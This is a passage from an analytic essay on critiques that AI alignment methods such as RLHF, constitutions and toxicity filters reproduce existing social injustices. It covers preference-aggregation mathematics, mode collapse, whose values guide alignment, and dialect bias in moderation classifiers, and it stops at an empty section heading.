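### Scale, and the comparison with an unaligned model

A biased recruiter and a biased model may reject the same applicant, so critics need to say what the model adds. One answer is speed, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that instant loan screening and automated filtering often run faster than people can deliberate. Another is feedback, because police who patrol a district heavily will record more offences there, and a model trained on those records will send officers back there.

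Peter and Devlin add that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied by concentrating them around the preferences of the group used for alignment. Variety can protect people, because an applicant turned away by one firm's prejudiced recruiters may find work at another firm whose recruiters have different prejudices. If all the firms use the same model, it may reject her at every one.

One objection is that an unaligned model may be worse. Peter and Devlin grant that alignment has let developers partly avoid the "toxic" views that earlier models picked up from their training data. Varshney recalls that the first warnings about language models were about huge internet datasets that over-represented white supremacist and misogynist material. Without alignment or some other correction, those prejudices would remain in the model.

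This is a good argument against anyone who would prefer the raw model, but the reproduction argument does not depend on preferring it. An aligned model can be better than a raw one and still help sustain an unjust arrangement. The relevant comparison depends on who is deciding. A developer deciding whether to use human feedback should compare the result with the raw model, while an employer thinking of buying the finished product should compare it with the recruiters it would replace. If the recruiters were already rejecting the same applicants, the purchase makes matters worse only if the model reaches more people, varies less in its decisions or is harder to challenge.

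The last premise, that safety tests miss all this, depends on what testers look for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception of alignment called "Social Judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends in the settings where people use it. The hiring model would then count as misaligned, and a suitable test ought to detect the problem.

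So nothing in the idea of alignment forces testers to ignore structural harm. To test for it, however, they would need to know how the employer uses the rankings and decide which trends are undesirable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) suggests that existing tests persist even when they cause injustice, partly because many well-meaning people follow established norms that no single actor created. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about present practice, and better tests could make it false.

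### The critics' own standard

The hardest objection is that the critics' idea of justice is also a human value, learned in the society they criticise. If unjust arrangements have discredited every existing value, they have discredited this one too. If some values are still sound, developers could align AI to those, and the critics' complaint is only about which human values developers choose.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004 to people who thought humanity too rotten to guide a powerful AI. He asked what they were comparing humanity with, since anyone who recoils from humanity's wishes is judging them by a standard that a human brain produced. He argued that "something nicer" for an AI to follow would also have to come from flawed human beings.

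The best reply comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985), he preferred the "connected critic", who argues with fellow citizens from principles they already share. He rejected the common picture of the social critic as an outsider, like an imperial judge who applies foreign principles to a colony. Following Marx, he explained that even an oppressive society supplies shared principles, because its rulers have to claim to serve everyone and cannot simply announce that they rule because it suits them. The intellectuals who defend them therefore set standards that the rulers will not meet.

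His main example is equality, which for the French revolutionaries meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. Anatole France mocked this limited equality as an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris. But the middle classes had also used broader meanings of the word to appeal to people below them, and later radicals took up those meanings to condemn the society the middle classes had built.

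Philosophers distinguish several versions of this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), internal critique uses standards that the people being criticised already accept, and external critique uses standards they do not. Immanent critique, which builds on Hegel and Marx, starts from norms that are often only implicit in a society's practices and tries to transform that society. Stahl's *What is Immanent Critique?* describes the aim as establishing that a society fails "on its own terms".

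Fraser illustrates the difference with meritocracy, and her example fits the invented firm. An internal critic would say that the firm claims to reward talent, but that birth largely determines who attends the favoured universities, so the firm should live up to its ideal. An immanent critic would say that the ideal undermines itself, because people who succeed on merit pass advantages to their children until birth counts for more than talent. A better ranking model might satisfy the internal critic, but the immanent critic would want people to revise the ideal behind it.

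Critics of AI safety research can therefore use human values to condemn social arrangements without contradicting themselves, but they must concede that premise 1 is only partly true. If a society's professed ideals are good enough to criticise it by, its existing values are not entirely corrupt. The critics' complaint is then that developers use people's conduct, rather than their ideals, as the standard. This is closer to alignment theory than the critics' tone suggests, since Yudkowsky also distinguished "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what they wish they were.

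Arguing from shared ideals may also limit how much a critic can demand. Fraser compares two eighteenth-century feminists who both wanted education for women. Mary Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her readers already held, arguing that educated women made better wives and more sensible mothers. Olympe de Gouges argued that women were men's equals, which required her society to adopt a new standard. A critic who can use only accepted principles may be able to make Wollstonecraft's kind of argument but not de Gouges's.

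Walzer would answer that new ideals grow out of old ones, when people reinterpret a minor part of an ideology and make it central. Fraser doubts that immanent critique can produce new ideals this way, and concludes that it needs an implausible account of what societies are, a flawed account of what gives norms their authority, or both. O'Connor defends it against her in *The Mechanics of Critique*, arguing that its force comes from the practical interests of the people in the situation, but the dispute remains open.

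The most awkward concession for the critics is that Walzer's method cannot prove that their reading of equality is correct. Workers may decide that they already have enough equality. Walzer thinks they can be wrong about facts, such as their real chances of rising, but he doubts that anyone can dismiss their view of equality's value as "false consciousness". A developer who adopts the critics' reading has therefore taken a side, and people who understand equality differently could complain that the developer is imposing somebody else's values on them through the model.

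The critic could instead claim that some arrangements are unjust whatever anyone believes, as many people would say of slavery. But, as Fraser points out, the critic would then have to explain why her principles are the right ones. Gabriel warns that encoding a single moral doctrine in powerful technology could lead to domination, and Varshney's charge of moral absolutism would apply to a radical doctrine as well as a conservative one. The critic can still ask who decides which human values a system follows and whether other people can contest the decision.

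### Locking in present moral errors

Some safety writers share the fear that AI will preserve today's injustices. They call this danger lock-in, meaning that an early event or decision fixes the future so firmly that later generations cannot correct it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats lock-in as a major obstacle to a good future. It also questions whether today's wide agreement on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy shows that people's moral views will converge.

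Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* repeats the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's reminder that common-sense ethics once endorsed slavery and bans on homosexuality. Yudkowsky similarly noted that many living people could remember when Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he wondered whether his own generation would soon look like barbarians. He criticised people who wanted to program an AI with a few great moral principles and no means of correcting them. Extrapolated volition was supposed to predict what future people would regret.

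He also thought that giving present people a veto over the result could block moral progress. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, he suggested, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have questioned abolition itself.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* says that alignment researchers generally take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. This is a sympathetic writer's description of their attitudes, so it is poor evidence about what their methods do, though it does count against the suggestion that they want to preserve society as it is.

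Safety writers and their critics differ over who can recognise a moral error. Yudkowsky wrote of practices that, like slavery, seem "normal and harmless" until people grow morally. But enslaved people already knew that slavery was harmful. Critics can argue that victims already know about many of the errors that safety writers hope to discover later, and that developers could ask them now. This is a strong point, but asking will not always work because, as Sen observed, victims may have lowered their expectations. Asking also will not reveal wrongs whose victims cannot speak, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages, which Yudkowsky listed among the practices that people might later see as horrors.

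### The legitimation argument

Critics also make a separate argument about the word "safe". The legitimation argument is that certifying AI as safe shields structurally harmful uses from challenge. Its premises are:

1. Governments and companies certify AI as safe on the strength of tests for faults, misuse and catastrophe.
2. These tests do not cover structural harm.
3. Officials, buyers and the public treat the certificate as an answer to wider objections.

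This claim is about how people react to a certificate, so it could be true even if the reproduction argument failed. A ranking model might reject exactly the people whom recruiters rejected before, and so add nothing to inequality, while its certificate made complaints easier to dismiss. A model could also entrench inequality without any certificate.

Deepak P fears that the label gives exploitative AI a "veneer of safety". Part of his evidence comes from European law-making. He finds that most mentions of safety in the European Union's draft AI law of April 2021 concerned the safety of people. In a December 2023 press release, the European Parliament promised that AI in Europe would be safe, and he infers that concern had moved from the safety of people to the safety of systems. One press release is thin evidence for this, and the sentence promising safe AI also promised respect for fundamental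 rights.

Deepak P's argument is stronger when he compares aims with plans. In its policy paper on the AI Safety Institute, the British government worried that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power", and the Global Partnership on AI invoked human rights and dignity in a 2023 declaration. He found hardly any visible effort to explain how anyone would pursue these goals. This supports the claim that safety work leaves out structural harm, but it does not show that anyone has accepted a safety certificate as a reply to a complaint about injustice.

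Public consultation could have a similar effect. Peter and Devlin cite the criticism that companies gain "a degree of political legitimacy" when they invite people to help write a model's rules but keep control of the model. *AI for Abolition?* (2025), which draws on the movement to abolish prisons, warns that focusing only on a system's discriminatory behaviour can hide the power relations behind its design.

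### The "right to safety" in American policing

Chen supports the legitimation argument with a historical comparison from *The First Civil Right*, the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book on how American liberals contributed to mass imprisonment. In 1947 a report from President Truman's administration, *To Secure These Rights*, presented freedom from violence as a basic civil right, which at the time implicitly meant protecting Black Americans from white supremacist violence. The Nation's *How White Liberals Used Civil Rights to Create More Prisons* explains that Truman treated lynching as a crime problem and each lynching as a separate act of prejudice. This made federal oversight, training and money for the police look like the remedy.

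According to Chen, the harm came from the definition, because the administration's promise of freedom from "lawless" violence made "lawful" violence by the state look legitimate. Reformers stopped asking whether the state should use so much force and instead asked whether officials had followed the rules. In Murakawa's account, much of the federal money later went into the war on drugs, which police fought mainly in non-white neighbourhoods.

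Chen thinks "safe AI" could narrow debate in the same way. Activists who object to constant surveillance, or to workers' loss of power, might be able to demand only audits, evaluations and risk management. He grants that AI should be safe and praises people who work to make it so.

Murakawa's test of police reform shows why the comparison is attractive. In The Marshall Project's *'Blame Liberals'* (2015), an interview about the book, she says that American police made about 75,000 arrests of Black children in 2011 in which the most serious charge was one such as loitering, vandalism, disorderly conduct or breaking a curfew. She says these arrests would be unacceptable even if a perfectly courteous officer had made every one, followed every rule and recorded it all. The invented firm's model is much like that officer, because its good conduct does not show that the job should be done this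 way.

The comparison, however, rests on a disputed historical claim. In *No Reason to Blame Liberals (or, the Unbearable Lightness of Perversity Arguments)*, Schlanger (2015) objects that Murakawa concentrates on federal policy and misses the more important decisions of states and localities. She also finds that Murakawa shows only that fairer procedures accompanied the growth of prisons, not that they caused it. The reviewer in Dissent's more sympathetic *Liberal Punishment* is not fully convinced that liberal law-and-order policy was necessary for mass imprisonment, but thinks Murakawa makes a strong case that liberalism is unlikely to undo it. This weaker conclusion is enough for Chen, whose argument requires only that safety procedures be a poor tool against structural harm, not that they create it.

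The mechanisms also differ. Truman and his successors gave money and authority to the police, the institution that reformers wanted to restrain. Government tests of AI models do not in themselves pay for hiring software or give employers new powers. The closest parallel is commercial. Peter and Devlin note that people credit alignment methods with the success of products such as ChatGPT, because these methods made models pleasant to use. If so, safety research has helped expand the industry whose effects the critics fear, although making a product useful does not give a company the authority to use force.

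A policy framed around "safety" can still address other concerns. Chen himself observes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI covered housing, work and education as well as technical rules for the most advanced models. But Bengio and colleagues moved toward what Chen feared when they left bias to other bodies, although they did not declare the subject settled.

The comparison is therefore useful as a warning but weak as a prediction. Neither Chen nor Deepak P documents a case in which a regulator, court or employer turned away a discrimination complaint because the system had passed its safety tests.

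## How human judgements become a training target

The reproduction argument assumes that safety methods treat existing values as the standard a system must meet. In RLHF, that standard is the score a reward model gives each possible answer. Engineers derive these scores from many small choices by human raters, and the engineers' methods affect whose judgements count, even when nobody has discussed the methods in those terms.

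### From comparisons to a score

When raters choose between two answers, X and Y, the reward model has to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices. Developers usually link the scores to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a wider gap predicts a larger majority for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

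If 70 per cent of raters prefer X and 30 per cent prefer Y, the best-fitting gap between the scores of X and Y is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A split of 90 to 10 would give about 2.2, so the gap still reflects how far the raters disagreed.

The formula that turns raters' choices into scores was designed for one person who wavers, choosing X seven times out of ten. When developers fit it to a crowd, they construct what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical user". The gap between the two answers' scores is 0.85 whether every rater wavers this way or 70 per cent firmly prefer X and 30 per cent firmly prefer the other answer, so it does not reflect why the raters disagreed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, explains that the method treats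 conflicting judgements as noisy readings of a single truth. That is reasonable when raters are checking a sum and some make mistakes, but much less so when they disagree about whether years spent caring for a child should count against a job applicant.

Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent systems often take a majority vote of the human judgements on each comparison before fitting the scores, so a 70–30 split produces the same label as a 95–5 split.

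### From a score to behaviour

When developers train the language model to earn high scores, they also want it to keep what it learned earlier, so they subtract a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

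new probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × e^(r/β)

With two answers, this multiplies the starting odds of X by e^(0.85/β), which is the same as 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. If the model starts out giving X and Y equally often, the results are:

| Penalty strength β | Odds of X against Y | How often the model gives X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% |
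| 0.25 | 30 to 1 | 96.7% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

The raters are the same in every row. An engineer who weakens the penalty to get higher average scores can turn a judgement held by three raters in ten into an answer that users see about once in 4,800 requests. This can happen without anyone disliking the minority or even knowing that it exists. Setting β = 1 does not guarantee proportional treatment either, because the 70 per cent figure assumes that the model starts out giving both answers equally often. If the model already gave X 70 per cent of the time, the same setting would raise this to 84.5 per cent.

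*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward. A model gets the most reward by always giving the top-scoring answer, however narrow its lead, and the penalty only weakens this incentive. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar effect when answers are scored only as right or wrong. When β is small and the model cannot reach the ideal mix of answers, a gain in correctness eventually outweighs any departure from the starting model.

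A real model chooses among a vast number of answers and may never reach the exact optimum, so the example shows the direction of the pressure but not its size in any product. The pressure is welcome if X is the correct dose of a medicine and 30 per cent of raters got it wrong, because the model then gives the correct dose 99.98 per cent of the time. But the arithmetic is the same when the 30 per cent are right, or when they are the only people the answer affects.

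### How much each group cares

A choice between X and Y also leaves out how strongly the rater feels. Suppose each person values an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The 70 per cent of raters who pick X are nearly indifferent, valuing X at 0.6 and Y at 0.5, while the other 30 per cent value X at 0.1 and Y at 0.9. Averaged over everybody, X is worth 0.45 and Y 0.62, but X still gets the higher score because more raters picked it.

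*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case closer to the critics' concerns. A company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

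More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which answer has the highest average value. An intuitive reason, given by Halpern and colleagues, is that a population indifferent between two answers can produce exactly the same record as one split evenly into passionate camps. Slightly richer data would help. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

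But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. A method that gave the low-income students extra weight for feeling strongly would do the same for a small group who passionately wanted the chatbot to insult somebody. Critics who want the students to count for more therefore need another reason, such as the risk that the students will lose their chance of going to college. That reason concerns people's interests, which Gabriel distinguished from their preferences, and comparisons do not record interests.

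### An unplanned voting rule

When raters disagree, fitting one set of scores to their judgements amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify the voting rule as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Given unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score ranks answers by their Borda scores. This happens because each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one at the best fit, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

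The rule does not always give the highest score to the answer most raters prefer. If 60 per cent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each other answer, so it averages 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and all of its comparisons against C, so it averages 70 per cent. C averages 20 per cent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A.

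B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours such compromises and penalises polarising answers, which can protect a minority from an answer it detests. Critics of the rule complain that it rewards blandness. Describing RLHF as simple majority rule is accurate only if developers first take a majority vote on each pair. In this example, that would have made A the winner.

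The outcome also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. The alternatives in real training usually come from a language model, which may offer many near-copies of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores of other answers, and a proposed correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. They also report that a real reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, because it scores every answer with the same limited set of parameters. The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

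### What merging preferences costs

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by what they call distortion, which is the average satisfaction users would get from the best possible model divided by the average they get from the trained one. A distortion of 1 means that the trained model satisfies users as much as the best possible one would, and a distortion of 2 means that they get half of what was achievable. A method's distortion is the highest value it can produce for any population.

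It depends on how reliably raters choose what they value more, a quantity that can be called c. At c = 5, a rater offered a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3 per cent of the time. If each user supplies only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method must suffer, for some population, a distortion of at least

(c/2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

At c = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method could leave some populations with roughly 40 per cent of the satisfaction they might have had. Reliable raters make the problem worse, because if someone almost always picks the better answer, we can't tell from their choices how much better it is.

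RLHF does worse than this minimum. For large c, its distortion is at least about c, twice the unavoidable amount, even when the model can move any distance from its starting point. When the model has to stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with c, or without limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare. A rival method, Nash learning, achieves the minimum. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. Some of the distortion therefore comes from the choice of method and not from disagreement itself.

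These figures are worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) found lower ones using people's real ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, then used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got about 78 per cent of the satisfaction that its own best fixed mix of coffees would have given it. Their new method, which can give different mixes to people in different groups, cut the distortion to 1.08.

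The comparison matters for the critics' case because even Nash learning, the best available method for the population as a whole, served one group noticeably worse. The remedy is also limited, because developers must name the groups in advance and the system must know who belongs to them. The groups may overlap, but the guarantee covers only those on the list. Developers who listed women and carers would have no guarantee for women who are carers unless they also listed that group separately.

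Separate answers also cannot settle a conflict over a single decision, such as which of two applicants gets a job. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study systems whose decisions affect more than one person. They say that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. They show how to maximise average welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. They illustrate this with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

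They also examine "random dictatorship", which follows the preferences of one person picked at random. Raters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, as they can under the Borda count. In the 70–30 example it would choose Y 30 per cent of the time. Engineers thus have several workable rules to choose from, and a critic who says that alignment *must* erase minority judgements is mistaken. But mathematics does not determine how large a harm engineers should permit or which groups they should protect.

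### Narrower answers after alignment

The worked example predicts that training will narrow a model's answers, and researchers have found this narrowing, which they call mode collapse, in many models. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a growing tendency to favour a small set of responses, the "mode", over the wider range of plausible ones.

The most informative measurements come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers release copies from each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the study drew 16 answers and estimated how many differed in meaning. The base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, and the finished models gave about 1.8. Vocabulary did not shrink in the same way, so the finished models mostly reworded the same content. On PRISM,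 a collection of prompts that the study used to test whether answers converged on a single perspective on contested topics, a version trained to reason step by step lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity.

But most of the narrowing happened earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning version lost 62 per cent of its diversity there, averaged over all tasks, as it learned to imitate sample answers written by just two other models. Training on preference pairs removed only another 4 per cent of the original diversity. A second version, which learned from more varied examples, lost 38 per cent in fine-tuning and 23 per cent in the preference stage. For these models, the arithmetic of β explains at most a minor part of the narrowing, and the choice of examples to imitate matters more.

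Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, such as wrong answers to questions that have a correct one. In creative writing, the finished models' stories were more alike, but they won over 97 per cent of comparisons with the base model's stories. However, Karouzos and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it may have the same bias towards conventional stories as the models it was assessing.

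Other tests also found narrower output. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and found much less variety after instruction training. Larger models mostly produced less varied stories than smaller ones. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time when prompts called for an even spread across several options.

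*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that different companies' models are converging on the same ideas. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also very similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

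Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble one another. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. But nobody had measured how alike human answers would be, and changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collapse is not inevitable, because some models vary more than the human data they are supposed to match. There is therefore good evidence that alignment narrows the range of answers from many individual models, but much weaker evidence for a shared "hivemind".

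*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that raters tend to favour text to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternative is equally correct. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore still push towards conventional text, and hiring more raters with the same tendency would not help. This finding may be useful to the critics because it gives the reproduction argument a specific mechanism. But conventional text can be harmless, as with a dull metaphor. To connect the finding with discrimination, researchers would need to show that the answers that disappear are ones that disadvantaged groups need, as in the Pell Grant example.

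### Whose values researchers have in mind

The formulas work with any group of raters, so a paper can use them without naming the group. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Andrew Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values a system should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

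Schmer-Galunder (2026) explains in *Culture in the Code*, an anthropologist's critique of the field, why substituting preferences for values matters. She borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A rapid contraction of an eyelid may be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and only someone who knows the setting can tell which. A rater's click is ambiguous in the same way, since it may express a moral principle, a taste for short answers or a wish to finish work. She wants "thick" alignment that takes account of such meanings, but she concedes that the anthropologist's usual method, living among people for one to three years, is impractical for AI developers.

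The 94 papers are an imperfect sample. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations and kept those that focused on value alignment. All four starting papers are closely tied to training models on human preferences, so papers that cite them are especially likely to treat preferences as the target. The sample also misses work from 2025 and 2026 on distortion and conflicting raters.

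The annotators also often disagreed. They gave the same answer only 51 to 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, described them thinly or thickly, or recognised one basic value or several. They agreed at least 75 per cent of the time on the three main findings, but this is partly because the answers were lopsided, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was only 0.22 on whether a paper defined values, so the 79 per cent is best read as "most".

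Alignment researchers can reply that many of these papers did not need a definition. An engineer can test whether one reward model predicts choices better than another without deciding whose choices should count. Smart and colleagues quote one paper that calls its approach "agnostic" about ethics and another that assumes researchers can prevent catastrophic behaviour without first settling hard questions about human values. This reply is persuasive for AI safety in its narrow sense, since people who disagree about fair hiring can still agree that a model should not deceive its operators. It is less persuasive once a company sells the same model for ranking job applicants. Smart and colleagues worry that if each researcher leaves the question of values to somebody else, today's habits will become standards.

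Developers have sometimes disclosed whose preferences they used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, stated that its procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with human values more broadly. This disclosure answers a charge of concealment, but it also confirms the critics' point that the training target was a small group's judgement.

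### Principles in place of raters

Language models guided by a written constitution now make some of the comparisons that human raters used to make. If developers then fit a reward model to these judgements and optimise against it, the same formulas apply. A judging model that favoured X in 70 per cent of comparisons would produce the same gap of 0.85, and a weak penalty would widen it in the same way.

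Under a constitution, however, a minority's claim can prevail without a majority of votes if the drafters include it. Outsiders can also read a published principle and object to it, which is hard with the millions of numbers inside a reward model. The critics' description of alignment as copying present opinion therefore fits a constitution less well than it fits RLHF.

Yet Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution moves the problem of combining preferences to the level of principles. People with different views must still agree on the principles, and somebody must use discretion when two of them conflict. A rule that a model should treat job applicants fairly would not settle whether the invented firm may count years out of work against them. The judging model would have to decide that, probably by drawing on what it had learned from existing text. It would still have to interpret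 the principles in this way if the public helped write them.

A constitution can also reassure buyers. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give access to its archives because the company claimed that its constitutional method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the method. This gives some support to the legitimation argument that officials treat a safety label as an answer to wider concerns. However, it is only one case, and Smart and colleagues take it from an article by one of their co-authors. It also concerns a purchase, and no one used the label to dismiss a complaint about discrimination.

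### Aligned for whom

If every target comes from somebody's judgement, it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying with whom. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) builds a theory on this point. He treats alignment as a relation and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. His framework comes from economics, where a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent" who may not do what the principal wants.

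He argues that alignment can fail in three ways. A system's formal objective may not match the real goal, as when a police force uses arrests to measure crime. People may be unable to see or check what the system is doing. Or the system may serve some principals at the expense of others. He divides the principals into "shareholders", who make, deploy, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The invented firm's model can therefore be well aligned for the employer but badly aligned for the applicants it rejects.

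LaCroix expects the difficulty to grow as systems become more general and reach more people, because more of those people will want incompatible things. He contrasts these systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which has a narrow goal and relatively few people with a direct stake in it. He concludes that alignment is a matter of governance and that technical design alone cannot "solve" it.

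He accepts that technical methods could preserve disagreement, as the work on distortion suggests. But he objects that companies want a product that gives everyone consistent answers, so they have a commercial reason to remove differences. That is plausible for a chatbot, though a company might also profit by tailoring answers to each user. It hardly matters for the hiring model, because the customer is the employer, not the applicants. LaCroix's theory can describe the applicants' position exactly, but it does not determine how much weight their interests should have against the employer's. He leaves that to institutions through which affected people could contest the system's goals, and a rejected applicant at the invented firm has no such institution.

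## Safety measures that treat groups unequally

Guardrails depend on human judgements, as reward models do. To build a filter for abusive language, developers usually collect messages, have people label the abusive ones and train a classifier to predict the labels. If the labellers mistake a group's ordinary speech for abuse, the classifier learns the same mistake, and a platform that uses it will block ordinary messages from members of that group. The safety measure itself then causes the harm, unlike the invented firm's safety tests, which failed to detect harm done by the model.

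### Filters that mistake dialect for abuse

The best-documented case concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that in widely used collections of labelled tweets, those with features of the dialect were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or if its author identified as African American. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), the worst classifier in that study wrongly flagged 46 per cent of harmless tweets in the dialect.

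Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five produced the same kind of racial bias, so one bad dataset could not explain it. The researchers warned that such filters might discriminate against the people who are often the targets of online abuse.

Part of the fault lay in the labelling. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which tweets were in African American English, the annotators became significantly less likely to call those tweets offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports a later finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on those annotators' labels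 would silence Black users and let through abuse aimed at them.

The error can spread from filters to the models that write text. Developers "detoxify" a language model by steering it away from text that a classifier scores as toxic, or by removing such text from its training data. If the classifier wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, detoxification also steers the model away from that dialect. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that detoxification made language models perform worse on minority dialects.

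*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises research that found similar problems at other stages of training. Automated quality and toxicity filters removed a disproportionate amount of African American language from pre-training data, and the dialect made up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. Reward models were about 4 per cent less accurate on text in the dialect and often scored it lower.

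Sabadin and colleagues describe a study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens trade mock insults partly to cope with real hostility, but the service could not tell mock insults from real ones. In another test, researchers gave four moderation models harmless sentences in which people used a slur about their own group with pride or affection. The models classified only 18 to 40 per cent of these sentences correctly. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because developers had trained them on many examples of it.

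If a platform reduces these false alarms by making its filter less sensitive, it also lets through more abuse. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 0.5 for toxicity, and ordinary messages in a dialect often score 0.6. Raising the limit to 0.7 would let those messages through, but also abuse that scores 0.65, including abuse aimed at the dialect's speakers. The filter has to get better at telling the two kinds of message apart. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tried to do this by training a classifier to retain less information about dialect. This reduced false alarms for African American English by 2.2 to 3.2 per cent without making the classifier less useful, a small reduction given that the rate could reach 46 per cent.

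### Human feedback and covert prejudice

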